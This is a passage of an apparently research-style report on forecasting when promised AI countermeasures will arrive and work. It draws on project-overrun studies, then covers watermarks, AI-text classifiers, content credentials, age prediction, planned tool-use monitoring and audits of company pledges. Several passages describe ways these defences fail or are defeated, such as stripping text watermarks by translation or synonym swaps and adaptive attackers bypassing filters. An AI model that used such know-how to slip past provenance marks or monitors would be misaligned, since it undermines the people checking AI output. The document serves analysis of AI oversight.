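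Costs are also an imperfect guide to dates. For promised software and weapons, the most relevant records are those about time. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao (2001) studied "vaporware", software that companies announce well before they can sell it, and argued that some firms announce early on purpose to discourage competitors. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the schedules of major weapons programmes every year. A forecaster choosing a broad class for AI monitors should look to records like these before using records of motorway projects.

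### How carbon capture plans became a discounted forecast

Carbon capture and storage means trapping carbon dioxide, for example at a power station or factory, and burying it underground. Many plans for limiting climate change depend on it although little of the capacity exists yet, much as a developer might rely on a future safeguard. Researchers in this field have used a past failure rate to lower their estimates of how much of the promised capacity will be built.

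*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) starts from the capacity that companies planned and the capacity in operation from 2002 to 2022. According to the paper, an earlier wave of plans around 2010 would have brought today's capacity to about 0.27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if companies had carried out all of them, but actual capacity is 0.04 billion. The paper puts the failure rate of those plans at 88%.

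This is close to what the two capacity figures imply, since 0.04 is 85% below 0.27. The small difference may be because some of the 0.04 was already running before that wave. The comparison comes more than a decade after the plans were made, so a plant that was three or four years late would have been counted as a success, and delay alone can't explain the shortfall.

The next step was to apply failure rates to the new plans. If companies build everything they have announced, capacity will reach 0.34 billion tonnes a year by 2030, about eight times the present level. Kazlou and his co-authors left existing capacity untouched and discounted only the part that had not been built:

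capacity in 2030 = operating capacity + planned additions × (1 − failure rate)

They then varied the volume of plans and the failure rate, because companies could announce more projects before 2030 and might get better at finishing them. In their headline case, plans double between 2023 and 2025 and the failure rate halves, which gives 0.37 billion tonnes. Calculating from the rounded published figures gives nearly the same number, and the other combinations can be calculated the same way.

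| New capacity planned (billion tonnes a year) | Share that fails | Total capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | None | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 88% | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 44% | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 44% | 0.38 (published as 0.37) |

At the old failure rate, less than a quarter of the promised total would exist in 2030. Doubling the plans at that rate would add only 0.03 or 0.04 billion tonnes. The discount therefore depends much less on the number of new projects than on whether they are better than the old ones.

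*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* compares these totals with the scenarios collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The main figure of 0.37 billion is lower than most scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C and higher than most of those for 2 °C. For the years after 2030, the paper uses the growth of other technologies as a guide. It estimates that to stay on track for 2 °C, capacity would have to accelerate at least as fast in the 2030s as wind power did in the 2000s, and after 2040 it would have to grow faster than nuclear power did historically.

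Jewell and Kazlou (2024), in *Major step up in carbon capture and storage needed*, conclude that the industry is unlikely to store more than 600 billion tonnes this century. The total roughly doubled when Kazlou and colleagues assumed no failures and growth as fast as that of flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station smoke. Because they changed both assumptions together, the result does not show how much of the increase comes from the failure rate.

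The weakest point is the assumption that failures will fall by half. It may be reasonable, since companies can learn from the first wave, but it is a scenario that the record does not support. The record comes from one wave of projects, many of which depended on similar policies and prices, so the 88% is less certain than it would be if the projects were independent. A forecaster with only the 88% and the current plans would estimate 0.08 billion tonnes, and would have to explain any higher number.

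The failure rate also leaves out any shortfall after a plant starts operating. According to *Feasibility of Carbon Dioxide Storage Resource Use within Climate Change Mitigation Scenarios*, working projects are estimated to store 10–20% less than their stated capacity. Allowing for this would reduce the 0.08 to between 0.06 and 0.07. This correction is small compared with the failure rate, so most of the loss in carbon capture occurs before plants start operating.

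### Edinburgh's tram, ten years later

All of these counts show that promises tend to be too optimistic, but not that a forecast based on past cases would have been accurate. The Edinburgh tram is a good place to check, because it was the first project to get an official reference-class forecast. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) gives the figures.

In December 2007 Edinburgh approved a budget of £498.1 million for a tram line from the airport to Newhaven, on the coast, to open in early 2011. The tram opened on 31 May 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculate the overrun at 52% in real terms. According to the rail figures that reviewers used in 2004, the project had a 50% chance of staying within a 40% overrun and an 80% chance of staying within 57%, so the actual overrun fell between those two levels.

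This is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 2004 forecast was for a different route, Line 2. The line that opened was shorter than the one in the 2007 budget, so a comparison of the same length of line would show a larger overrun. The 2007 budget also included £49.1 million for contingencies, whereas the reviewers in 2004 had applied their percentages to the base cost alone. The final bill was 73% above the 2007 base cost, which exceeds the 68% that nine out of ten rail projects had stayed within. Flyvbjerg also helped to write the guidance containing the percentages, so he was partly assessing his own method.

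The project's own forecasts were far worse. Its managers simulated the listed risks and concluded with 90% certainty that a 15% allowance would be enough. A 2007 review estimated, also with 90% certainty, that the delay would be no more than 21 days.

The managers knew about the outside view but gradually reduced their allowance for optimism. Official guidance suggested adding 44% to early cost estimates. They cut this to 24%, arguing that they were managing 237 identified risks, and expected it to be near zero once they had signed the contracts. They also argued that a tram was standard civil engineering, a class that consisted of three road schemes in the Mott MacDonald study. The wider rail data were available at the time and would have shown that a 57% allowance used up all the spare money in the budget. Flyvbjerg and Budzier judge that this was typical of similar projects rather than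 unusually careless.

AI developers could do the same thing without intending to mislead. A team that has planned carefully will have a list of everything it has done to avoid delays, and each item looks like a reason to expect better-than-average results. Flyvbjerg and Budzier would allow a reduction only for a measure already shown to work. In Edinburgh, the contracts that were supposed to remove the risk had not been tested, and a dispute with the contractors broke out a week before track-laying was due to start on the city's main street.

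### Tests on larger sets of projects

One tram project is too little evidence to judge how well the method forecasts. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used data from real projects to compare it with the methods that managers commonly use. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which runs through a plan thousands of times with different random outcomes for each task, and earned value management, which compares the work done and money spent so far with the plan and projects the rest from that. Reference-class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

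This is more useful than the transport evidence for judging deadlines because it tests forecasts of time directly. It supports using the outside view over the usual alternatives, though the most accurate of the three methods can still be quite inaccurate.

In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam studied how to choose a reference class. They interviewed 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy about which properties, such as industry or size, make projects comparable, and took the six best. They then sorted 52 finished projects into classes by one or more of these properties and used each class to correct the managers' original forecasts.

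When projects were grouped by one property, the corrected time forecasts were 2.2 percentage points more accurate on average. The gain was 6.9 points with five properties and 6.6 with six. For cost forecasts, the gain rose from 1.1 points to 3.8 and then fell to 3.2. Classes of more similar projects gave better forecasts up to a point, even though each class contained fewer projects.

These are preliminary results from a small sample, and the five-property result is hard to rely on. Even if each property had only two values, five of them would divide the 52 projects into 32 groups, with fewer than two projects per group on average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30 projects in a class. They also warn against narrowing a class without a statistical reason. Overruns on light railways resemble those on other railways, so limiting a class to light railways would throw away information.

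The same reasoning favours a broad class for a dozen AI promises.

Servranckx and his co-authors also tried a more cautious correction, which accounted for the spread of past errors as well as their average. It made the forecasts worse than the managers' originals, by 6.4 points on average for time and 4.1 for cost, probably because it overcorrected. This matters less to a developer that deliberately plans for a long delay than to someone who wants the most accurate single date, since a pessimistic date can be right for a release decision and still score badly on average accuracy.

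### What carries over to AI defences

The gap between opening and use should carry over to technical countermeasures, since a defence that depends on other people's cooperation can fail as the railways did. Builders and AI developers have also both delivered less than they promised. For example, Edinburgh shortened its tram line, and Fable 5's filters were imprecise.

Software can change much faster than a railway, as the quick arrival of Fable 5's safeguards showed. Typical construction delays could therefore overestimate how late a classifier will be, even if software developers break a similar share of their promises.

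The size of a cost overrun does not reliably indicate the length of a delay. Construction of Edinburgh's tram line began in 2008 and was due to take about three years. It took about six, while the cost rose by 52%. A forecaster would need evidence of how cost overruns relate to delays in software projects before using cost data to predict when a monitor will arrive, and the transport studies do not provide it.

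Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most when a project is new to the people doing it but not to the world, and concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. By that reasoning, the older counts are more useful for forecasting another misuse classifier than for forecasting a monitor for systems that outperform their overseers.

Flyvbjerg also warns that generous reserves tend to be spent because they are available. The same may be true of time. If a company publicly assumes that its monitor will take 14 months, its engineers feel less pressure to finish in three. One remedy is to keep the team's internal target separate from the date used in the release decision.

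The largest difference between a bridge and an AI safeguard is that the safeguard has adversaries who adapt to it. Traffic and weather wear a bridge down, but people attacking a safeguard study its design for the weakest point, and they can share what they find and try again with a better model. The Amazon bypass of Fable 5 came to light within three days of release. A filter's test results may be out of date within a month, while a bridge that passes inspection on opening day will very probably still be standing.

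The older counts can therefore help forecast when a defence will be released, but not how long it will hold. For that, a forecaster needs cases in which somebody was trying to defeat the defence, and the date of each test.

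## Case histories of promised AI countermeasures

Nobody appears to have published an on-time rate for promised AI defences, so estimating one requires collecting cases first. The table below lists eleven promises made between 2018 and 2026. They were picked by hand, most drew press coverage, and six came from OpenAI, so a rate calculated from them cannot serve as a base rate for AI defences in general.

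Each promise counts as due on the first date the promiser gave, even if a later date replaced it. Promises without a date are marked with an asterisk and count as due twelve months after the announcement. Twelve months is arbitrary, and choosing it after the outcomes were known is a weakness. The performance column relies mainly on the makers' own evidence, because independent tests set a stricter standard. "Unclear" means no public evidence settles the matter.

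| Who | Promised | Defence | Due | Released | Performed as claimed | Wide use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | April 2018 | AI that grasps the nuances of hate speech | April 2023 to April 2028 | In part | Disputed | Cut back in 2025 |
| Apple | August 2021 | Scanning photos for known child-abuse images | End of 2021 | No, dropped December 2022 | Unclear | No |
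| OpenAI | November 2022 | Watermark in ChatGPT's text | November 2023* | About November 2026, EU only | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI | January 2023 | Classifier for AI-written text | January 2023 | On time, withdrawn July 2023 | No | No |
| Google | May 2023 | Watermark in its AI-made media (SynthID) | May 2024* | August 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Content credentials in its images | Early 2024 | February 2024 | Yes | No |
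| OpenAI | May 2024 | Media Manager, an opt-out tool for creators | Start of 2025 | No | Unclear | No |
| European Union | June 2024 | Machine-readable marks on AI output (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | In full only from 2 December 2026 | Unclear | No |
| California | September 2024 | Marks and free detection tools (SB 942) | 1 January 2026 | From 2 August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Age prediction in ChatGPT | December 2025 | January 2026 | Unclear | Yes |
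| OpenAI | August 2026 | Monitoring of all workloads that use tools | August 2027* | Pending | Pending | Pending |

A defence can fail to arrive because it does not work, its owner withholds it, or too few people adopt it. OpenAI's attempts to label AI-generated content include an example of each.

### The classifier for AI-written text

OpenAI released a free tool for detecting AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The tool was a language model trained on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI system. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of the AI-written English texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

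Those figures make the tool close to useless for catching pupils who submit chatbot essays. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by a chatbot. At the published rates, the classifier flags 52 of the chatbot's essays and 72 by pupils, so pupils wrote more than half of the flagged essays. OpenAI told people not to base decisions on the tool alone, and said it was unreliable on passages under 1,000 characters, on code and in languages other than English.

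On 20 July 2023, less than six months after launching the classifier, OpenAI withdrew it because of its low accuracy. OpenAI had already disclosed this problem at launch, and the withdrawal notice added nothing new. The company had released the classifier partly to learn whether an imperfect tool would be useful, and evidently it was not.

Whether OpenAI's classifier counts as a broken promise is debatable. OpenAI released the tool the day it announced it and disclosed the error rates, so in a literal sense it performed as claimed. The table lists it as a failure because OpenAI withdrew it for inaccuracy, which amounts to an admission that it failed. A forecaster could have predicted this from the launch figures alone, without a reference class.

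OpenAI also doubted whether detection would keep any advantage in the long run. People can edit a text until it evades the classifier, and OpenAI can retrain the classifier on such texts, but people can then edit again. The new classifier had replaced an earlier one that performed much worse on text from recent models.

### The text watermark

A watermark avoids some of this contest because the model's developer builds the signal in from the start. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from several candidates, and a watermarking system uses a secret key to tilt those choices slightly. No single choice looks odd, but over a few paragraphs the choices form a pattern that a detector with the same key can find.

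Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a system for watermarking AI-written text in a public lecture in November 2022 and said a colleague had a working prototype. The company gave no release date. When it withdrew its classifier for detecting AI-written text in July 2023, it committed to deploying ways to identify AI-made audio and images, but promised only research for text.

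On 4 August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's watermark had been ready for about a year and that the company had argued over it internally for about two years. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, said that release was "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI responded the same day in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate but gave several reasons for holding it back. Anyone could remove the mark by running the text through a translator or another AI model, or by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting it. The mark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Even a low rate of false alarms would also produce many across a large volume of text. At a rate of 1%, a university that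 checked 50,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse 500 students.

There was a commercial reason too. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to the *Journal* (quoted in Willison, 2024). But the newspaper also reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not.

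In 2024 an outsider could not tell which reasons mattered most, but later events help. In August 2026, Information Age reported, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its marking to text, without explaining how or when. On 5 October it introduced a watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), as its response to the EU's AI Act. Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the watermark went live in ChatGPT in November, while Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) says October. Either way, OpenAI released a text watermark more than three years after it reportedly had one ready.

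The technical objections remained. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) and about 80% of passages half that length. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* adds that translation still removes the mark and that detection in European languages other than English ranges from 42% to 69%.

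So OpenAI released a tool with the same weakness it had cited as a reason for waiting. It did so when the law required it, and turned the watermark on by default only where the law applied. In the EU, the watermark covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex on every plan. Elsewhere, developers must switch it on themselves, and can do so only for some models. Qazinform's *OpenAI to watermark EU-generated text* quotes the company: "We are not making text watermarking a global default at launch." Anthropic, under the same law, marks text from its new models worldwide.

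OpenAI's textGrain watermark arrived within two months of the legal duty, which is good evidence that the delay came mostly from reluctance. Engineering may explain some of the delay, since textGrain may differ a lot from the version that was ready in 2023. OpenAI reports that textGrain does not measurably harm the quality of the model's answers, and it gives developers precise control over how much the watermark reduces the variety of the model's wording. A company that cared about quality could reasonably have waited for these improvements, but the timing would then be a coincidence.

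A forecaster estimating in 2023 when OpenAI would release its watermark would have done better to ask what the company stood to lose by releasing it, and whether anyone could penalize it for not doing so. The state of the engineering alone suggested a release within months.

It is harder to judge whether the watermark performs as claimed. In 2024 OpenAI described its method as effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing". The drop to 66% after light editing seems inconsistent with that claim, though the two statements may refer to different systems and tests. The watermark is clearly not in wide use. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) relays a prediction that students who submit a chatbot's work now run a much higher risk. That seems unlikely for now, because OpenAI gives the detector only to researchers and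 expert organisations it approves, so teachers may receive watermarked essays without being able to detect the mark.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are a record attached to an image, video or sound file that lists the tool that made the file and any later edits. A cryptographic signature makes the record hard to fake. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of software companies, camera makers and online platforms. When a ChatGPT user generates a picture of a caterpillar and then adds a Santa hat, the record shows both steps.

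In January 2024, in a post about that year's elections, OpenAI promised to add provenance credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model "early this year". It did so in February. In May it promised to do the same for its video model Sora when that model launched broadly, and it did. These are the clearest cases here of countermeasures arriving on time. OpenAI also accurately warned that people could remove the credentials, though they could not easily alter them.

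A credential helps a viewer only if every step between the generator and the viewer preserves it. The image tool has to write the credential, editing software has to update it, the hosting platform has to keep it, and an app has to display it to somebody who looks. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 24% of images would reach a viewer with a readable credential.

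By August 2026, the main AI providers had converged on the provenance standard for images, audio and video (InfoQ, 2026). But the provenance record can be lost afterwards. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, downloads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format can all destroy it. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms, and only one told its users that the video was not real.

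OpenAI had foreseen the difficulty by May 2024, when it wrote that the system would need collective action and that platforms and others who handle files would have to keep the metadata. It was also slow to do its own share beyond the first step. It did not obtain formal C2PA conformance, which lets other companies' systems recognise and pass on its records, until 2026. On 19 May 2026, 27 months after the credentials first appeared, it opened a public page where anyone can check an image. The page could recognise only OpenAI's own output, and it gives no verdict when it finds no mark, since someone may have removed it.

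In May 2026 OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to its images as a second signal in case the credentials in the metadata are lost. The case is awkward for a forecaster because OpenAI kept its promise in the month it had set, but the underlying defence, a public that can see where images come from, has still not arrived.

### SynthID

Google's SynthID was easier to deliver because at first it needed nobody else's cooperation. At its developer conference in May 2023, Google promised to build watermarking into its generative models from the start, and in August it released SynthID to some cloud customers for AI-made images. The system changes pixels in ways people cannot see and handles sound similarly, so the mark remains when the file loses its metadata. Google says the mark survives cropping, resizing and compression. It later extended SynthID to text and video.

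Google owned the model, the detector and the watermark, SynthID, so it could add the watermark to its products without persuading any outside platform. By August 2026 most of its AI output carried a watermark. Other companies were slower. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio on 31 July, and in August Anthropic began marking Claude's text with a version of it. According to Gameblog, Google has since released a public detector that reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia.

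SynthID's score for wide use in the table is therefore recent. At the end of 2024, it had been released but only one company used it. Most outside adoption came within a few months of the EU's legal deadline, which probably did more to spread SynthID than the three years it had already been available.

### Promises that lapsed, slipped or remain open

OpenAI's Media Manager fits none of the three causes, because there is little sign that anybody built it. On 7 May 2024 the company announced a tool that would let artists, writers and publishers identify their works and choose whether OpenAI could train on them. "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025," OpenAI wrote. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, took this to mean by the start of 2025, while VentureBeat took it to mean some time during that year.

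OpenAI missed both dates. Its last public statement about Media Manager came in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it." This is one person's recollection, but OpenAI does not appear to have released the tool since. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (February 2025), OpenAI argued against an opt-out regime like the EU's on the ground that it lacked clear and scalable technical standards, though Media Manager was supposed to set such a standard.

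While the promise stood, OpenAI could cite it in answer to critics, and it might have helped the company against copyright claims. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool and that OpenAI would use it to defend taking their work. He was talking about a finished tool, but a company can use an unfinished one the same way for as long as people expect it to arrive.

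On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that, later that year, iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child-abuse images. Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Privacy groups objected that governments could order Apple to search for other material. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted an earlier version of the matching software and found unrelated images that it treated as matches. Apple said the final system would have further checks. It postponed the launch in September and told *Wired* magazine in December 2022 that it had abandoned the plan.

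Apple and OpenAI each said their tool worked, but Apple held back its scanner and OpenAI its text watermark because of the consequences they expected from release. Nobody knows whether the scanner would have performed as claimed on a billion phones. In December 2021, Apple did release another part of the same package, a feature that warns children about nude images in messages, so a more generous count could treat the promise as half kept.

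Zuckerberg's forecast is hard to score because it was long-range and loosely worded. On 10 April 2018 he told a US Senate hearing that he was optimistic that, over five to ten years, AI tools would handle some of the linguistic nuances of hate speech and flag it more accurately. Facebook reported that the share of removed hate speech its systems found before any user reported it rose from 38% in early 2018 to 97% by late 2020. But that percentage excludes hate speech the company never removed, and internal estimates that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 suggested that automated removals covered only 3–5% of views of hate speech. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations and went back to relying on user reports. The ten-year period ends in April 2028, so the table treats the forecast as a censored case.

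OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT arrived a little late. In September 2025 the company announced a system that would estimate whether a user was under 18 and apply stricter rules if so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October that age-gating would roll out more fully in December. The general rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow. The system relies on signals such as the age of the account and the hours when it is used, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Because the system runs on OpenAI's own servers, it went into wide use almost as soon as OpenAI switched it on. Wide use does not show that the system is accurate, and OpenAI did not promise a particular error rate.

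The newest case dates from August 2026, when OpenAI said it aimed to monitor every workload in which its models use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It is too early to judge the outcome. Only OpenAI can see what share of its workloads the monitors cover, so outsiders will depend on figures the company chooses to publish. Most workloads should be easy to monitor, but the last few per cent should be hard, because they include engineers' experiments and unusual internal systems outside the normal setup. A promise to cover every workload is therefore much less likely to be kept than one to cover 95%.

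### Marking duties in law

A legislature can also promise a countermeasure by requiring companies to provide one from a certain date. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, but only for new services. An amending law passed in July gave services already on the market, which included nearly every product in use, until 2 December.

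The EU set the deadline for marking AI-generated text before anyone knew how well text could be marked. In May 2026, less than three months before the deadline, a study for the European Commission (2026) assessed whether existing techniques could tell AI text from human text, survive editing, resist forgery, let outsiders check the result and work across providers. It concluded that the techniques were promising. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission published its guidelines on the marking duty on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty took effect.

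Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral signed the code of practice accompanying the regulation, and a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. On 2 December, however, Clubic reported that Anthropic was still preparing marks for its older models. The regulation calls for solutions as effective and reliable as the technology allows, but Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, found no clear legal benchmark for what that means.

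The duty also fails to cover many of the people it was meant to cover. Users can run openly downloadable models on their own computers with no watermark, and can pass marked text through one to remove the watermark. No tool yet reads every provider's mark, according to Gameblog, so anyone who wants to know where a text came from may have to consult several detectors, some of which are closed to the public.

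California's SB 942, signed in September 2024, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text, the hardest medium to mark. The law was to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in October 2025 a second law, AB 853, postponed it by seven months to 2 August, the day the EU's duty began. OpenAI extended its public checking tool to audio on 31 July, two days before the new deadline.

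Both legislatures missed their original dates, by four and seven months. Those delays were short compared with the text watermark's three years. They were also public, so outsiders don't have to guess whether California has quietly dropped its requirement, as they had to with Media Manager.

### How the count changes with the stage

Two of the eleven promises are censored, Zuckerberg's forecast and the monitoring of tool use. The other nine give these counts.

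| Stage | Reached by the original due date | Reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 3 of 9 (33%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Performed as claimed | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| In wide use | 0 of 9 (0%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

Only the classifier, SynthID and the content credentials were released on time. Every defence on the list eventually came out except Apple's scanner and Media Manager, but none was working and in most people's hands on the promised day. By the end of 2026, only SynthID had both performed as claimed and come into wide use.

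Changing the scoring rule moves the release figure nearly as much. If the legislatures' revised dates count, five of the nine were on time, or 56%. Also allowing a month's grace would add age prediction and raise the rate to 67%. A stricter scorer could leave out the classifier, because OpenAI never promised it in advance, and the text watermark and SynthID, because their promises had no dates. That leaves six cases with one on time, or 17%. None of these choices is unreasonable, so someone who wanted a particular answer could pick a rule that produces it.

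The counts at the later stages are low partly because the table counts a promise as successful only where there is evidence. Six of the nine promises are "unclear" on performance. If age prediction and the three marking schemes all performed as claimed, the rate at that stage would rise from 22% to 67%, but the rate for wide use by the due date would still be zero.

Three of the nine promised countermeasures were released on time. With the same prior as in the invented example of nine promises, that gives an estimate of 35%, with a 90% interval from about 13% to 60%. That interval is too narrow because the cases are not independent. OpenAI made five of the nine promises, and it released its text watermark because of Article 50, so two rows of the table partly record the same event.

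A defence can also be withdrawn after release. Seven of the nine defences had been released by December 2026, but only six were still running, because OpenAI had withdrawn the classifier after 170 days. A developer that counts on a defence for several years needs to know how long past ones lasted, and most of the defences on this list are too recent to show this.

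## Independent checks of pledges and of the tools delivered

Much of the evidence in the case histories came from the companies that had made the promises. Outsiders have checked such promises in two ways. In a pledge audit, they score each company on whether it kept each of its commitments. In a performance test, they measure how well an existing tool works, ideally on material its makers have never seen.

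### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording. For example, the companies had promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. This promise became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies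 had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gap.

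The scores are less precise than they look. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, which the paper calls substantial agreement. But they awarded about half of the points, so random scoring would produce agreement about half the time. After the usual correction for chance, their agreement is about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which statisticians normally call moderate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

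Only seven of the 30 indicators clearly concern technical defences, and they include the best and worst results.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance, all 16 companies | 4 | 92.2% |
| Watermarking and provenance, the 8 companies with audio or visual models | 4 | 83.9% |
| Model-weight security, all 16 companies | 3 | 17% |

The commitment on watermarking and provenance covers only sound, images and video. Eight of the companies make no models that produce these, but all eight got full marks on this commitment. The 83.9% figure is therefore more useful, and it is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only company with such models that scored zero. OpenAI lost no points for withholding its text watermark, because the commitment does not mention text.

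The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The lower one fits the other results. Eleven companies scored zero, and the three best (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each earned two points out of three. The remaining two companies can have earned at most one point each, so the total is at most eight points out of 48, or 17%.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they did not find sufficient public evidence. They acknowledge that a company could have kept a commitment without telling anyone, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. This matters most for weight security, where a company with excellent security could score zero because it kept quiet about details that might help a thief.

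Companies could also earn points for doing very little. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described a similar problem in 2024. The companies had promised rewards for people who report flaws, but Google, Microsoft and Meta left jailbreaks out of their reward schemes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, said that a scheme without jailbreaks arguably still kept the promise.

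### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. Its eight commitments included building tools such as watermarks and classifiers, detecting deceptive content on platforms, and labelling it. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results.

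The signatories had three chances to report: a letter from US senator Mark Warner, a progress page on the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85% of companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

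A commitment counted as addressed if the company wrote anything about it, so 66.4% is not the share of commitments that companies kept. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it, and rated a commitment as "not met" if the company did not report on it. In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. The rest went to companies that had reported but skipped that commitment, as Anthropic did with educating the public.

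Google's ratings varied with how specifically it described its work. On educating the public, its update for the accord's website was rated "partially met" because it described its work only in general terms. Its letter to Warner was rated "met" because it listed specific projects, including €25 million for media literacy. To allow for this, the Brennan Center combined each company's best ratings from the three reports, but a company with a good public affairs department would still do better than an equally diligent company without one.

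### The Seoul safety commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 come closer to giving an on-time rate because they had a due date. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework describing which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the frameworks were due before the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

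In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still counted 12 and named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI on its devices. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

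Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) had kept the promise, and the number did not change in the nine months after March. This appears to be the latest full count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers nine companies, including two from the list of six. It found that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish one.

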